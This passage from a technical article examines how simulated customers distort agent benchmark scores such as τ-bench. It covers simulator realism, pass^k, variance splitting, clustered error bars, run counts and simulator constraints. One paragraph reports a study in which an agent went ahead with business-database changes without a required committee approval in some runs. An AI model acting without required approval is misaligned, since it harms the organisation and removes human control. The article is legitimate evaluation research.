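| SimulatorArena method with GPT-5-mini | 79 | 57 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra with user profiles | 73 | 42 |
| Luna with user profiles | 72 | 40 |

The correlation between the two columns is about −0.06, which is practically zero, though six simulators are too few for a firm conclusion. The τ²-bench method was second worst at ranking agents despite its high resemblance score. It is meant to simulate customers with fixed goals, so its poor result on open-ended creative work doesn't show that it would rank customer-service agents equally badly.

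Research on search engines supports a similar conclusion. *SIMEVAL-IR* (Zerhoudi, 2026) tested simulators that imitate how people click on search results. A common check of their realism is to train a classifier to tell real sessions from simulated ones, and the harder this is for the classifier, the more human-like the simulator is judged to be. Zerhoudi compared the results of this check with how closely each simulator's ranking of ten artificial search systems matched the ranking based on relevance judgements. The correlation was 0.09 over 48 measurements from two datasets.

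One simulator clicks mainly on relevant results near the top of the page, and another considers only position. On a log of AOL searches, the classifier found them almost equally easy to distinguish from real users. But the first reached a Kendall's τ of 0.82 when ranking the search systems, and the second reached only 0.07. The second simulator's clicks don't depend on the quality of the results, so they can't show which system is better.

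The correlation was near zero overall but 0.51 on the AOL data alone, so realism may still matter. Another measure, how closely the simulator matched the depth at which people click, predicted ranking agreement better, with an absolute correlation of 0.43 across both datasets. The 48 measurements come from only four simulators, each tested on two datasets with six random starting points, so they provide less information than 48 separate simulators would. None of the four held a conversation, and the one labelled as a language model was a simplified click formula.

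Even so, the result fits what Zhou, Sun and colleagues found in customer service. They scored user models out of 100 for their resemblance to people, combining style, information sharing, clarification, reactions to errors, success rates and ratings. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 60, ranking 28th of 31, yet the agent's success rate with it was as close to the human results as the rate with another group of people. GPT-5.1 scored 74 but distorted success rates twice as much as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A natural-sounding conversation is therefore weak evidence that a benchmark's scores are accurate, and developers should check the scores directly.

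### Can published scores be compared?

No single user model is standard across published results for the τ-bench family.

| Results | User model |
|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues, original retail and airline | GPT-4, version of June 2023 |
| Barres and colleagues, retail, airline and telecom | GPT-4.1 |
| Inspect Evals, results for GPT-5 | GPT-4.1 |
| Cuadron and colleagues, original and corrected tasks | Claude Sonnet 4 |
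| Shi and colleagues, banking | GPT-5.2 |
| Yano and colleagues, failure analysis in Japanese | GLM-5.2 |

GPT-4.1 is the closest to a default user model, since τ²-bench used it and later researchers have reused that setup. But scores from different rows of this table aren't directly comparable, because changing the user model alone can shift a score by 9 points, which is more than the gap between many neighbouring agents in a ranking.

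GPT-5's published airline scores are 45.3% with Claude Sonnet 4 simulating the customer and 58% with GPT-4.1. The tasks, the number of runs and possibly the agent's settings also differed, so the user model's share of the gap is unknown.

Scores within one leaderboard are easier to compare if every entry uses the same user model, simulator prompt, task version and rule for dropped runs. The simulated customer then shifts every agent's score in a predictable way, unless it makes more errors with some agents than with others. Scores are harder to compare if each developer can choose the user model, because a developer could gain several points by choosing one that plays a more forthcoming customer.

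The simple model also suggests a way to convert scores from one user model to another. Its formula is linear in p, so an agent's expected score with one user model is a linear function of its expected score with the other. Finding that line takes two agents of clearly different ability, each run with both user models, because strong and weak agents shift by different amounts. A third agent would test whether the customer's errors are the same for every agent. If its score fell well off the line, no general conversion would be safe.

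## What do repeated runs measure when the customer also varies?

Repeated runs measure how consistently the agent and the simulated customer succeed together. Benchmark developers repeat each task to test whether an agent is reliable, but a customer who makes mistakes in only some runs produces the same mixture of passes and failures as an unreliable agent. If each run had an independent 12% chance of a critical customer error, even a perfect agent would pass all eight runs of a task only 36% of the time.

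### pass^k and pass@k

pass^k ("pass hat k") is the chance of success in all of k runs. Yao and colleagues contrast it with pass@k, an older measure from code generation, which is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. pass@k suits a programmer, who can test several attempts and keep one that works. A customer-service agent usually gets one conversation to solve a problem, so a company cares more about pass^k.

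Suppose an agent runs a task n times and passes c of the runs. The estimates for that task are:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. The benchmark's figure is the average of these values over all tasks. An agent that passes three runs out of four gets the following values:

| k | pass^k | pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
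| 2 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 |

When three of four runs pass, three of the six possible pairs of runs contain two passes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 3/6, or 0.5. Squaring the pass rate of 0.75 gives 0.56, and this method overstates reliability on average because a pass rate from four runs is only an estimate. A developer needs at least k runs per task to estimate pass^k.

Barres and colleagues describe pass^k in passing as the fraction of k runs that succeed. That would be the ordinary pass rate, which is 0.75 in this example for any k.

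### From GPT-4o to current agents

In the original experiments, GPT-4o passed 61.2% of its retail runs, but its pass^8 was under 25%. If every task had been equally hard for it, pass^8 would have been only 2%. GPT-4o must therefore have passed some tasks almost every time and others rarely.

Agents from 2026 do much better. GPT-5.6 Sol ran three times on each airline task that Yano and colleagues had no reason to change, and it failed 6 of the 123 runs. Its pass^3 was therefore between 85% and 95%, depending on how many tasks those failures fell on. The best telecom agent failed 5 of 342 runs, so its pass^3 was between 96% and 98%.

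Agents can be inconsistent even without a simulated customer, so a low pass^k in customer service is not necessarily caused by the simulated customer. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 software repair tasks and no simulated user. DeepSWE-preview, a model trained for such work, had an average pass rate of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. The stronger Devstral-2 averaged 63.5%, with a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%.

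### How the customer's errors enter pass^k

The table shows what a perfect agent would score if the customer's critical errors occurred independently in each run and always caused a failure. The three error rates are roughly those that human annotators found in retail, telecom and banking.

| Critical errors per run | pass^1 | pass^4 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 88% | 60% | 36% |
| 6% | 94% | 78% | 61% |
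| 2% | 98% | 92% | 85% |

The result is very different if the errors always fall on the same tasks. Suppose the customer misreads the instruction in the same 12% of tasks in every run and makes no mistakes in the rest. The average pass rate is still 88%, but pass^8 is also 88%, because every task has the same result in all eight runs. In an intermediate case, the customer makes no errors on half the tasks and makes an error in 24% of runs on the other half. The average is again 88%, and pass^8 is 56%.

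An audit that reports only an average error rate therefore can't show how much the customer's errors lower pass^8. Real errors probably fall between the two extremes, because a long instruction gives the customer more to forget than a short one.

The original GPT-4o result shows how large the effect could be. An agent that always solves 69.5% of the retail tasks and never solves the others is perfectly consistent. If simulated-customer errors spoiled 12% of its runs at random, its average score would be 61.2% and its pass^8 would be 25%, almost exactly what Yao and colleagues reported for GPT-4o.

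GPT-4o may still have been inconsistent. The 12% rate comes from a later customer, GPT-4.1, whereas Yao and colleagues used GPT-4 and attributed 36 of the 40 failures they read to the agent. But the drop from 61% to 25% isn't enough to conclude that the agent was unreliable, because an unreliable customer could produce the same two numbers.

Occasional leaks hardly affect pass^8. Suppose an agent can solve a task only when the customer leaks the answer, which happens in 10% of runs. The leaks raise its pass rate from 0 to 10%, but the chance of a leak in all eight runs is one in a hundred million. Simulator errors can therefore move the average pass rate in either direction, but they mostly lower pass^8, unless the customer leaks the same thing every time.

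A simulated customer can also change an agent's reliability even when the customer makes no mistakes. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, changed the language that the simulated customer used in τ-bench. The average success rate did not clearly change, but one agent's rate of conversation breakdowns changed by a factor of two to ten. The effect reversed in a second task domain, so it may depend on the agent and the task.

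### Why the customer's words can't simply be fixed

Recording the customer's messages once and sending the same ones in every run stops the customer from varying, but it works reliably only for the opening message, which comes before the agent has said anything. Later replies fit only if the agent asks the same questions as in the recorded run.

Repeated conversations are likely to diverge quickly. Bjarnason and colleagues compared pairs of runs of the same coding task and found that, for DeepSWE-preview at its usual temperature of 1.0, the median position of the first differing token was the fifth. In one pair of runs by another model, the reasoning was identical for 93 tokens, then one run planned to "search for" a piece of code and the other to "check" the source. The first run searched a single file, put its change in the wrong place and failed, while the second searched more widely and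 succeeded.

That pair ran at temperature 0, which should make a model's output identical every time. In practice, rounding in the arithmetic depends on how the hardware divides the work and which other requests it processes at the same time. A tiny difference can change which fragment is most likely, and that affects every later fragment. For DeepSWE-preview, temperature 0 only moved the median point of divergence from the 5th fragment to the 56th. The scores of whole runs varied at least as much as at the higher temperature, and for several agents they varied more.

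Fixing the random seed does not guarantee that the customer will behave the same way in every run. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) used a seed of 42 for the agent, the customer and the branching of conversations, aiming to make repeated runs deterministic. But a seed fixes only the random draws. If a rounding difference changes the agent's message, the customer can reply differently even with the same seed.

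Lowering the temperature also changes what the benchmark measures. With the same software, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1.0 and only 20.4% at temperature 0, a much larger difference than chance would explain. If a simulated customer's most likely reply is wrong, the customer will make that mistake in nearly every run at temperature 0, instead of only occasionally. The pass^k score will then look stable because the task fails consistently. Yao and colleagues set the customer's temperature to 1.0, and *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* set it to 0.7, so their pass^k figures are not strictly comparable.

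### Separating the agent's variation from the customer's

A developer can separate the customer's variation from the agent's by combining several samples of each. This works most cleanly at a single turn, because whole conversations diverge.

Take the Ivan Hernandez task, in which the customer should drop his request once he learns that the refund can't go to a gift card. The developer saves the conversation and the database just after the agent has explained this. The simulator then writes four different replies, and the agent continues four times from each. Two possible results are:

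| | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Reply 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The customer's reply decides the result | 4 of 4 pass | 4 of 4 pass | 4 of 4 pass | 0 of 4 pass |
| The agent's continuation decides the result | 3 of 4 pass | 3 of 4 pass | 3 of 4 pass | 3 of 4 pass |

Ordinary repeated runs could not distinguish these cases, because the agent passes 12 of 16 continuations in both. The variance of a pass-or-fail result is p(1 − p), which is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875 in each row. In the first row, all of it lies between replies, and in the second, all of it lies between continuations of the same reply. Over a whole benchmark, the split is:

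total variance = variance between tasks + variance between customer replies + variance between agent continuations

Real results will usually be a mixture. With only four continuations per reply, some replies will also do better than others by chance. To correct for this, the developer has to subtract the variance between continuations, divided by four, from the observed variance between replies.

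The customer's replies can vary without any of them being a mistake. In Yusuf Rossi's case, the result depended on whether he mentioned both exchanges at once, but the policy required the agent to ask. A good agent should cope with that kind of variation, so someone has to read the replies and decide which broke the instruction.

Harmless variation can be hard to distinguish from simulator error. *VitaBench* (2025), another benchmark with a simulated user, rated its simulator 9.48 out of 10 for keeping to the facts. Its examples of harmless variation include a user who "cannot eat spicy" food but says they prefer non-spicy food. An agent could reasonably treat a preference as optional, in which case the change of wording would decide the result.

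For whole conversations, a developer can instead pair each of several user models with each of several agents and run every pairing many times. This would also show whether some agents do better with particular user models. Seshadri and colleagues changed the user model but kept one agent, and they acknowledge that they can't tell whether the effect of changing the user model depends on the agent's ability.

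Some studies have divided the variance in agent scores by source without separating the agent's contribution from the simulated user's. In tests of voice agents, Bogavelli and colleagues found that repeated trials of the same scenario contributed more variance than differences between scenarios on all nine of their metrics. Their estimate of the variance between trials combines the effects of everything that changes from one attempt to the next, including the simulated caller.

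*ReasonBENCH* (2025), which tests reasoning rather than agents, appears to contradict this, because repeat effects accounted for only about 1% of the variance. But this component probably captures only shifts that raise or lower scores across a whole run. If one question flips from right to wrong and another from wrong to right, the change counts toward the unexplained remainder, which was about a quarter of the variance.

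### Why error bars should treat each task as one unit

Repeated runs of one task are not independent, because a simulated customer who leaves out a condition in one run may well leave it out in another. If five such failures are counted as separate evidence, the error bars will be too narrow.

The intraclass correlation measures this dependence as the share of total variance that comes from differences between tasks. A value of 1 means each task always gives the same result, and 0 means repeated runs of a task are no more alike than runs of different tasks. *No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) cites a value of 0.48 from ClawsBench, a benchmark of agents in simulated workspaces whose tasks were repeated 30 times. About half of the variance therefore came from differences between runs of the same task.

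Suppose the same value applied to an agent that passes 74% of retail runs, with five runs of each of the 115 tasks. The standard error would be 1.8 points if all 575 runs were treated as independent, but 3.1 points if the five runs of each task were treated as a cluster. Unlimited runs per task would reduce the clustered error only to 2.8 points, because the benchmark would still contain only 115 tasks.

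These figures describe how well the score predicts performance on other tasks of the same kind. For performance on these 115 tasks alone, task difficulty adds no uncertainty, and the standard error is 1.3 points. To compare two agents, a developer can calculate the difference between their scores on each task and average the differences. This removes much of the variation caused by task difficulty, since a hard task usually lowers both scores.

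A cluster bootstrap is a practical way to calculate the error bars. It resamples the tasks with replacement, keeping all the runs of each task together, and recalculates the score each time. The spread of the scores over several thousand resamples gives the error bar. The same method works for pass^k, whose error bars can be wide. With eight runs of each of the 50 airline tasks, a pass^8 of 36% has a standard error of about 7 points.

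Khurdi's own study, which counted harmful changes that agents made to business databases in 2,128 runs, shows why single runs can be misleading even when failures are rare. One task required the agent to wait for a committee's approval. Claude Opus 4.6 went ahead without it in 5 of 32 runs, so a single run would have missed the problem 84% of the time. In the main test group, no task produced damage in every run.

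### Princeton's reliability metrics

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) proposes twelve metrics to supplement the average score. The metrics cover consistency between runs, robustness to changed conditions, how well an agent predicts its own failures, and safety. The Princeton team ran 15 models five times on each task in the curated set of 26 airline tasks and in GAIA, a benchmark of research and reasoning tasks.

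Their measure of outcome consistency is:

C_out = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

Here p is the agent's pass rate on a task. The value for a task is 1 if every run gives the same result and 0 if half the runs pass. An agent that fails every run also scores 1, unlike with pass^k, so the measure separates reliability from ability. However, it still mixes the agent's variation with the customer's. If the customer randomly causes 12% of a perfect agent's runs to fail, the agent has a p of 0.88 on every task and a long-run consistency of only 0.58.

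Rabanser and colleagues found low outcome consistency in all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Agents chose similar kinds of actions from run to run but varied the order of those actions more. Over 24 months of model releases, overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA.

They set the temperature to 0 wherever a model allowed it and attributed the remaining variation to causes such as rounding. On τ-bench, that explanation holds only if the simulated customer's replies were not sampled at random either.

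The simulated customer can also affect Rabanser and colleagues' other metrics. To test robustness to wording, they paraphrase the task and tell the simulator to use a matching style, such as casual speech with filler words. If the score falls, the agent may have misunderstood the new style, or the simulator may have dropped a condition of the task while imitating it. They also point out that an agent looks overconfident when it solves a task but the grader fails it because the answer key is wrong. A run spoiled by the simulator would have the same effect.

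The Princeton leaderboard, *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, shows how much the average can leave out. Its outcome consistency values are all multiples of 1/26, so they appear to be the share of tasks with the same result in every run, not values of the formula above. If so, with five runs per task, we can calculate bounds for pass^5.

| Agent's average | Tasks with the same result every time | Possible pass^5 |
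|---|---|---|
| 83.1% | 20 of 26 | 65–77% |
| 80.8% | 17 of 26 | 54–65% |
| 78.5% | 13 of 26 | 38–50% |

The first and last agents are less than 5 points apart on average, but at least 15 points apart on pass^5.

Errors by a fairly reliable simulated customer could account for all of the first agent's inconsistency. An agent that always solved 23 tasks and never solved the other 3 would produce the same figures if customer errors made 7 of the 115 runs on the solvable tasks fail. That is a 6% error rate, the same as in the telecom audit. We can't tell from the leaderboard's numbers whether this happened.

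### How many runs are enough?

The number of runs needed depends on how small a difference a developer wants to detect. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each of their agent configurations ten times on all 500 coding tasks, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The best and worst of the ten scores were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart, depending on the configuration, so a 2-point improvement seen in a single run could easily be luck.

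They recommend choosing the number of runs with a power calculation. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of full runs per agent is approximately:

runs = 15.7 × (σ / δ)²

σ is the standard deviation of the score from run to run, and δ is the difference to detect. With their typical σ of 1.5 points, the answer is 9 runs for a difference of 2 points and 36 runs for a difference of 1 point. They also recommend publishing pass@k and pass^k alongside the average.

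The τ-bench domains need more runs because they contain fewer tasks. If individual results vary as much as in the coding tests, σ would be about 3 points for the 115 retail tasks, which is consistent with the 1.2 to 3.5 points that Seshadri and colleagues measured. Detecting a 2-point difference would take 36 runs per agent, while 6 runs would be enough to detect a 5-point difference. For the 50 airline tasks, σ would be nearly 5 points, and detecting even a 5-point difference would take about 15 runs. Barres and colleagues paid about $40 for one run of every task in three domains, so 36 runs would have cost about $1,440 per agent.

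Most published studies use fewer runs than this.

- *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents in business software, shows how unstable a single task can be over three runs. On an expense claim, the model Qwen scored 0.80 in the first run and 0.10 in the last.
- *AgentLens* (2026) repeated one coding agent's evaluation five times. Its overall index had a standard deviation of only 0.94 points out of 100, yet 16 of the 32 test cases passed in some runs and failed in others.
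- *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) took the opposite approach and ran each pairing 52 times on a single coding task. This gives a detailed picture of the variation on that task but can't show how much tasks differ.

Five runs per task, the number used at Princeton, are enough to find many unstable tasks and large differences between agents, but too few to rank agents 2 points apart in a domain as small as retail or airline.

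### What extra runs can't correct

More runs reduce the scatter in both the average and pass^k, but not the bias. If the simulated customer spoils 12% of a perfect agent's runs at random, the agent's pass^8 will converge to 36% as the developer adds runs.

Chen found an extreme example in software that scores τ-bench conversations. The benchmark's grader works out the correct end state by resetting the database and carrying out the answer key's actions, but it doesn't restore the agent's version afterwards. This is harmless in the benchmark's own software, which uses the grader's first result. Chen's software scored each conversation again after it had ended, so it compared the answer key's end state with itself.

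The recorded success rate over 4,320 conversations was 94.3%. When Chen replayed the agents' tool calls on a clean database, the rate was 65.5%. The fault had affected every batch of runs in the same way, so repeating the test would only have made the wrong score look more certain. The correction lowered the agents' scores by 24 to 34 points and changed which agent ranked first.

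## How well do constraints on the simulated customer work?

Constraints reduce the simulated customer's mistakes, but some work much better than others. In *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026), a test of coding agents, revising each user message before the agent saw it cut the share of flawed conversations from 17.5% to 2.5%. Written instructions are less effective because user models often break them. The best-known design, used in τ²-bench's telecom domain, gives the customer a mock phone so that it is harder for the customer to invent facts about the device, but this probably explains only part of that domain's low error rate.

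### Better instructions

The easiest constraint to add is a clearer prompt. Barres and colleagues divide each task instruction into the reason for the call, what the customer knows, what the customer doesn't know, and how to behave. In one airline task, Sophia Silva wants to book the same flight she took on May 10. The instruction lists her name and user ID as known and the flight number as unknown, so the simulator doesn't have to infer from the number's absence that she doesn't know it. Saying "I don't know" is part of the role, and the agent has to look up the flight.

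The general prompt also forbids the simulator from inventing details or disclosing information too early, and it provides an out-of-scope marker to use when the instruction doesn't contain an answer. A language model has to write something at every turn, so without this marker it is more likely to make up an answer.

Barres and colleagues did not compare conversations with and without these rules. But GPT-4.1 still made 40 errors per 100 conversations in retail and 47 in airline with the rules in its prompt. The seven user models that Jain and Sandhu tested also had an explicit rule about gradual disclosure, and breaking it was their most common failure.

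### A customer with a phone

In the telecom tasks, many of the facts the customer needs are in a database instead of in the instruction. The simulator has a mock phone with 15 tools that read its state and 15 that change it. A program creates the fault before the conversation starts. The simulator may use the phone only at the agent's request and must report what the tools return.

Barres and colleagues present a conversation in which a customer, John Smith, reports that his phone shows "No Service". The setup program has turned on airplane mode and dislodged the SIM card. He is instructed to consider the problem solved when the status bar shows a signal.

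The agent finds his account and asks whether airplane mode is on and whether he can see any signal bars. The simulator checks the network status, and the tool returns ten lines, including one showing that the SIM card is invalid. The customer reports that airplane mode is on and there are no bars, but doesn't mention the SIM card because the agent hasn't asked about it.

He then turns off airplane mode at the agent's request. He reports that the status bar still shows no signal. The agent asks him to check the SIM card, learns that it is invalid, and has him remove and reinsert it. The status bar now shows full signal, so the customer says the problem is solved. He sends the stop marker only after the agent has said goodbye.

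Without the phone, the simulator would have had to make up the result of each step. After the first repair, it might well have reported that the signal was back, because such conversations usually go that way. The agent would then have stopped, and the run would have failed because the SIM card was still loose. The phone also keeps the customer's reports consistent, because its state changes only when someone acts on it.

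Two small errors remain in the same conversation, but neither affects the result. The agent asks for a phone number, a customer ID, or a name with a date of birth, and the customer gives both his number and his name. His instruction also tells him to show mild frustration after the first failed repair, but he only asks what to try next.

Other errors can do more damage. Nothing forces the simulator to use the phone or to report its results correctly. In Jain and Sandhu's picture-messaging example, the customer contradicted what its phone showed, although Sierra claimed in its announcement of τ²-bench that the simulator won't make contradictory statements about network status.

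The phone can't stop the customer from ending the conversation too early either, which caused all eight telecom errors in the audit. It also doesn't control what the customer agrees to. In another telecom task, the customer is willing to buy 2 GB of extra data but doesn't want to change plans. A simulator that tends to agree with the agent could still accept a new plan.

### Did the phone cause the lower error rate?

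Barres and colleagues attribute the telecom customer's lower error rate to the constraints that the phone and its tools place on the customer's behaviour. Their breakdown of the errors only partly supports this. The table shows their counts as errors per 100 conversations.

| Error | Retail | Airline | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of conversation rules | 22 | 19 | 0 |
| Dropped condition | 8 | 11 | 0 |
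| Invented fact | 4 | 15 | 0 |
| Premature ending | 6 | 2 | 16 |
| Total | 40 | 47 | 16 |

The phone should most directly reduce invented facts. These were common in the airline domain but rare in retail, so preventing them explains little of the gap between retail and telecom. Most of that gap comes from breaches of the conversation rules. The phone may have reduced these too, by giving each turn a clearer structure, but agents could usually recover from them. Premature endings were more common in telecom than in the other two domains.

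The tasks differ in other ways that could explain the missing errors. Retail instructions often contain several conditions, such as the gift-card condition in Ivan Hernandez's task. John Smith, in the telecom task, only wants a signal, so the simulator has no such condition to forget. A program also assembled the telecom tasks from tested parts, which leaves less room for confusing instructions.

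The telecom grader also checks only specific conditions, such as whether the phone has service, while in retail the whole database has to match the answer key. A telecom run might therefore still pass even if the simulated customer agrees to the wrong plan, so the same kind of mistake is less likely to count as critical than in retail.

Jain and Sandhu's comparison is broader because they used the same seven user models in every domain. The first two numeric columns show how often the simulated customer satisfied every criterion, and the last shows how much GPT-5.5's pass rate depended on the user model.

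| Domain | Faultless customer, average | Faultless customer, range | Agent's pass rate, range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom | 55% | 25–78% | 83.3–96.5% |
| Airline | 78% | 58–94% | 64.0–92.0% |
| Retail | 82% | 65–93% | 58.8–88.6% |
| Banking | 82% | 75–89% | 41.2–45.8% |

All seven user models followed their instructions least reliably in telecom, so giving the simulated customer a phone doesn't make it follow instructions more reliably in general. Many of the violations were harmless, since the agent passed in 39.7% of all telecom runs despite a violation by the customer.

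The phone looks better in the last column, where changing the user model moved the agent's telecom score by 13 points, compared with 28 in airline and 30 in retail. The phone may have kept the customer's mistakes from deciding the result. But GPT-5.5 passed nearly all the telecom tasks with most user models, which left little room for its scores to differ.

A direct test would keep the telecom tasks but replace the phone with a written description of its state. Another test would give the retail customer tools, such as a page showing their orders. The simulator could then check that an exchange had gone through before ending the conversation, though the page would not help it remember that Ivan wants a gift card. Barres and colleagues say they have not yet investigated how to apply their method to the retail or airline tasks.

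### Taking the customer away

Barres and colleagues also tested agents in their No-User mode, which replaces the customer with a written summary of the problem and lets the agent control the phone. They reworded the policy to match, changing "ask the user to do X" to "perform action X".

When the simulated customer was removed, pass rates rose by 18 points for GPT-4.1, to about 52%, and by 25 points for o4-mini, to about 67%, partly because the task is easier without a customer.

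In the "No Service" task, for example, the agent needed only eight tool calls when there was no customer. It read all ten lines of the network status itself, so it could see the SIM card fault at the first check. With a customer, it received only the two facts it had asked about, and it needed seven messages to identify the customer, explain each step and interpret his replies. A deployed agent has to do this work too, even if the customer makes no mistakes.

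The audit can be used to estimate roughly how much simulator errors contributed to GPT-4.1's 18-point drop. If critical errors occurred at random in 6% of runs, they would lower a 52% pass rate by about 3 points. At 16%, the top of the audit's 95% interval, they would lower it by about 8 points. The difficulty of guiding someone else would then account for the remaining 10 to 15 points.

In a third mode, the agent received the full list of correct actions but still had to guide the customer through them. Both agents did better than in the ordinary test, and o4-mini gained more than GPT-4.1. This mode largely removes the need to diagnose the fault, but either the agent or the simulated customer can still cause a failure. A developer could isolate the simulator's errors by comparing the simulator with a simple program that carries out each request and reports the result exactly.

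### Checking each message

A developer can also check the customer's messages before the agent sees them. *APIGen-MT* (2025), a method for generating conversations to train agents, uses best-of-N sampling and self-critique, in which the simulator writes several candidate messages, evaluates them and sends the best one. This reduced but did not eliminate the randomness in the simulated customer's behaviour.

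Checking a message is easier than writing one, because the checker only has to compare a finished draft with the instruction. For example, a checker could have stopped Mei Kovacs from choosing a lamp as bright as her old one.

*Dialogue SWE-Bench* measured the effect of its revision step by removing it. Human annotators judged whether the simulated user was faithful, pursued its goal and respected the limits of its situation, for instance by not claiming to have run code. With revision, 97.5% of conversations were perfect on all three criteria, compared with 82.5% without it. These percentages are consistent with 3 and 21 flawed conversations out of 120. Respect for the limits of the situation improved most.

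This is the clearest evidence that any of these constraints works, but it comes from coding. A checker may be less effective in customer service if it shares the simulator's weaknesses. If both models tend to agree with the agent, the checker could let the simulated customer accept a refund that it should refuse.

### Keeping track of the customer's goals

*Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI* (Mehri, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method meant to stop simulators from forgetting parts of their task. A language model first splits the instruction into facts about the customer, rules of behaviour, objectives, requirements and preferences. After every exchange, a second model updates the status of each item, and the simulator receives the updated list before writing its next message.

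An objective can be incomplete, attempted or complete. "Attempted" means the customer tried but failed for a reason outside its control. In Ivan's task, cancelling only the air purifier would become "attempted" once the agent refused, and he could move on to his next request.

The researchers tested five user models on the original τ-bench tasks, with GPT-4o mini as the agent. The table shows the percentage of items the customer handled correctly, averaged over the five item types.

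| User model | Airline, prompt only | Airline, with tracking | Retail, prompt only | Retail, with tracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 82.7 | 84.1 | 82.0 | 81.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.8 | 87.2 | 82.8 | 85.8 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 86.1 | 86.4 | 84.8 | 87.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 83.7 | 88.3 | 83.4 | 85.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 90.6 | 90.6 | 87.5 | 89.3 |

Tracking helped in most cases, by up to 5.4 points, but Gemma's score fell by 9 points on a harder set of travel-booking tasks. All five models tested are open models from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones may have less to gain. The same tracking method produced the scores, which gives an advantage to a customer that follows the list closely. Human annotators agreed with the method's judgements 86% of the time.

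Repeating the whole instruction before each message also helped, though the list generally helped more. This fits the explanation by Mishra, Saeidi and colleagues that simulators lose track of their instruction as a conversation gets longer.

The average doesn't show how many critical errors tracking prevents. Even without tracking, the simulated customers handled at least 94% of objectives and requirements correctly. They did worst on rules of behaviour, such as being a private person who reveals little, scoring between 37% and 66%. Breaking such a rule usually causes a leak. The most useful improvement was probably in airline preferences, where the average over the five models rose from 83% to 94%. A forgotten preference can easily lead the agent to book the wrong flight.

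Tracking could also encourage leaks. A preference starts out as "misaligned" and becomes "aligned" only when the customer expresses it. If the tracker treated Ivan's wish for a gift card as a preference, the list would show it as misaligned from the first turn. This would help him remember the wish but might also prompt him to mention it before the agent brings up the refund.

*Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025) found a similar problem with checks for missing goals. A language model flagged 37 of 1,230 conversations because the customer had not followed its goal. In 10 of these, the customer had left out part of the goal because mentioning it would have been unnatural. For example, a customer that gets the ticket it wanted has no reason to mention its second choice.

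### Limiting what the customer can know and do

*ToolSandbox* (2024) adds a "knowledge boundary" and sample conversations to the simulator's instructions. The knowledge boundary lists what the user should and shouldn't know, including part of the expected result, so that the simulator can tell when the task is finished. The sample conversations show it how to behave. With both additions, GPT-4o had its lowest error rate as the user in every category. The error rate was also similar for different agents, so simulator errors are less likely to have distorted their ranking.

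The drawback of the knowledge boundary is that a simulator given part of the expected result can reveal it. The method therefore relies on the simulator to withhold everything on the list of things the user shouldn't know.

Other designs give the simulated user less to do. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer, the user only answers questions. The researchers took 20 tasks, stopped each at 20 points and asked several models to reply as the user. Human annotators judged more than 95% of each model's replies reasonable, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made no mistakes. *AppWorld-UL*, which also limits the user mostly to prepared answers, found little difference between user models. These figures are not directly comparable with those from τ-bench, where the customer has to pursue a goal over a whole conversation.

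A developer can also prevent the simulated customer from ending the conversation. In *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of business tasks, only the agent can declare the task finished, so stopping too early is the agent's own error. The run stops after at most ten further user messages. The simulator must also take questions and instructions, but not facts, from the agent's last message, which should make it less likely to accept a false claim.

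Shi and colleagues' banking tasks instead script the customer's response to particular events. For instance, if the agent asks about shipping, the customer requests express delivery. In Jain and Sandhu's results, the banking customer's reliability varied least between user models, from 75% to 89%. Scripted responses may have helped the weaker models, though the tasks also differ in other ways.

### Releasing facts only when the agent asks

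A rule can specify exactly what the agent must do before the customer reveals a fact. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026) trains agents with a strict simulated customer who gives information only when asked a specific, relevant question. The final evaluation uses the standard τ-bench prompt instead. A stricter customer would probably make the tasks harder, so the scores would no longer be comparable with published ones.

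*Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes a more detailed system for testing AI companions. Each simulated person has a list of things they might say, ranging from everyday facts to deep vulnerabilities. Each item has a condition the agent must meet before the person can reveal it, and a reply for the person to use until then. The person can still withhold the item after the agent meets the condition.

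In customer service, a rule could require the simulator to withhold Ivan's gift-card condition until the agent mentions the refund. If the prompt contains both the condition and the rule, the simulator can still reveal the condition too early. To make that impossible, the software would have to keep the condition out of the prompt until the agent mentions the refund.

Gradual disclosure also depends on the simulator remembering what it has already said. *PersonaForge* (2026) removed different parts of its simulator in 240 conversations with 40 simulated people. Removing the memory was the only single change that significantly affected several measures of behaviour, including gradual disclosure. The effect was modest, and disclosure was measured crudely, by comparing the length of the first message with the length of later ones.

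### Models trained to act as users

Most user models are assistants prompted to act as a customer. Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, trained a model specifically for the role. They first taught a small Llama model to imitate the users in about 200,000 real chatbot conversations. They then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to make it convey all its goals, end the conversation at the right time and sound like a real user.

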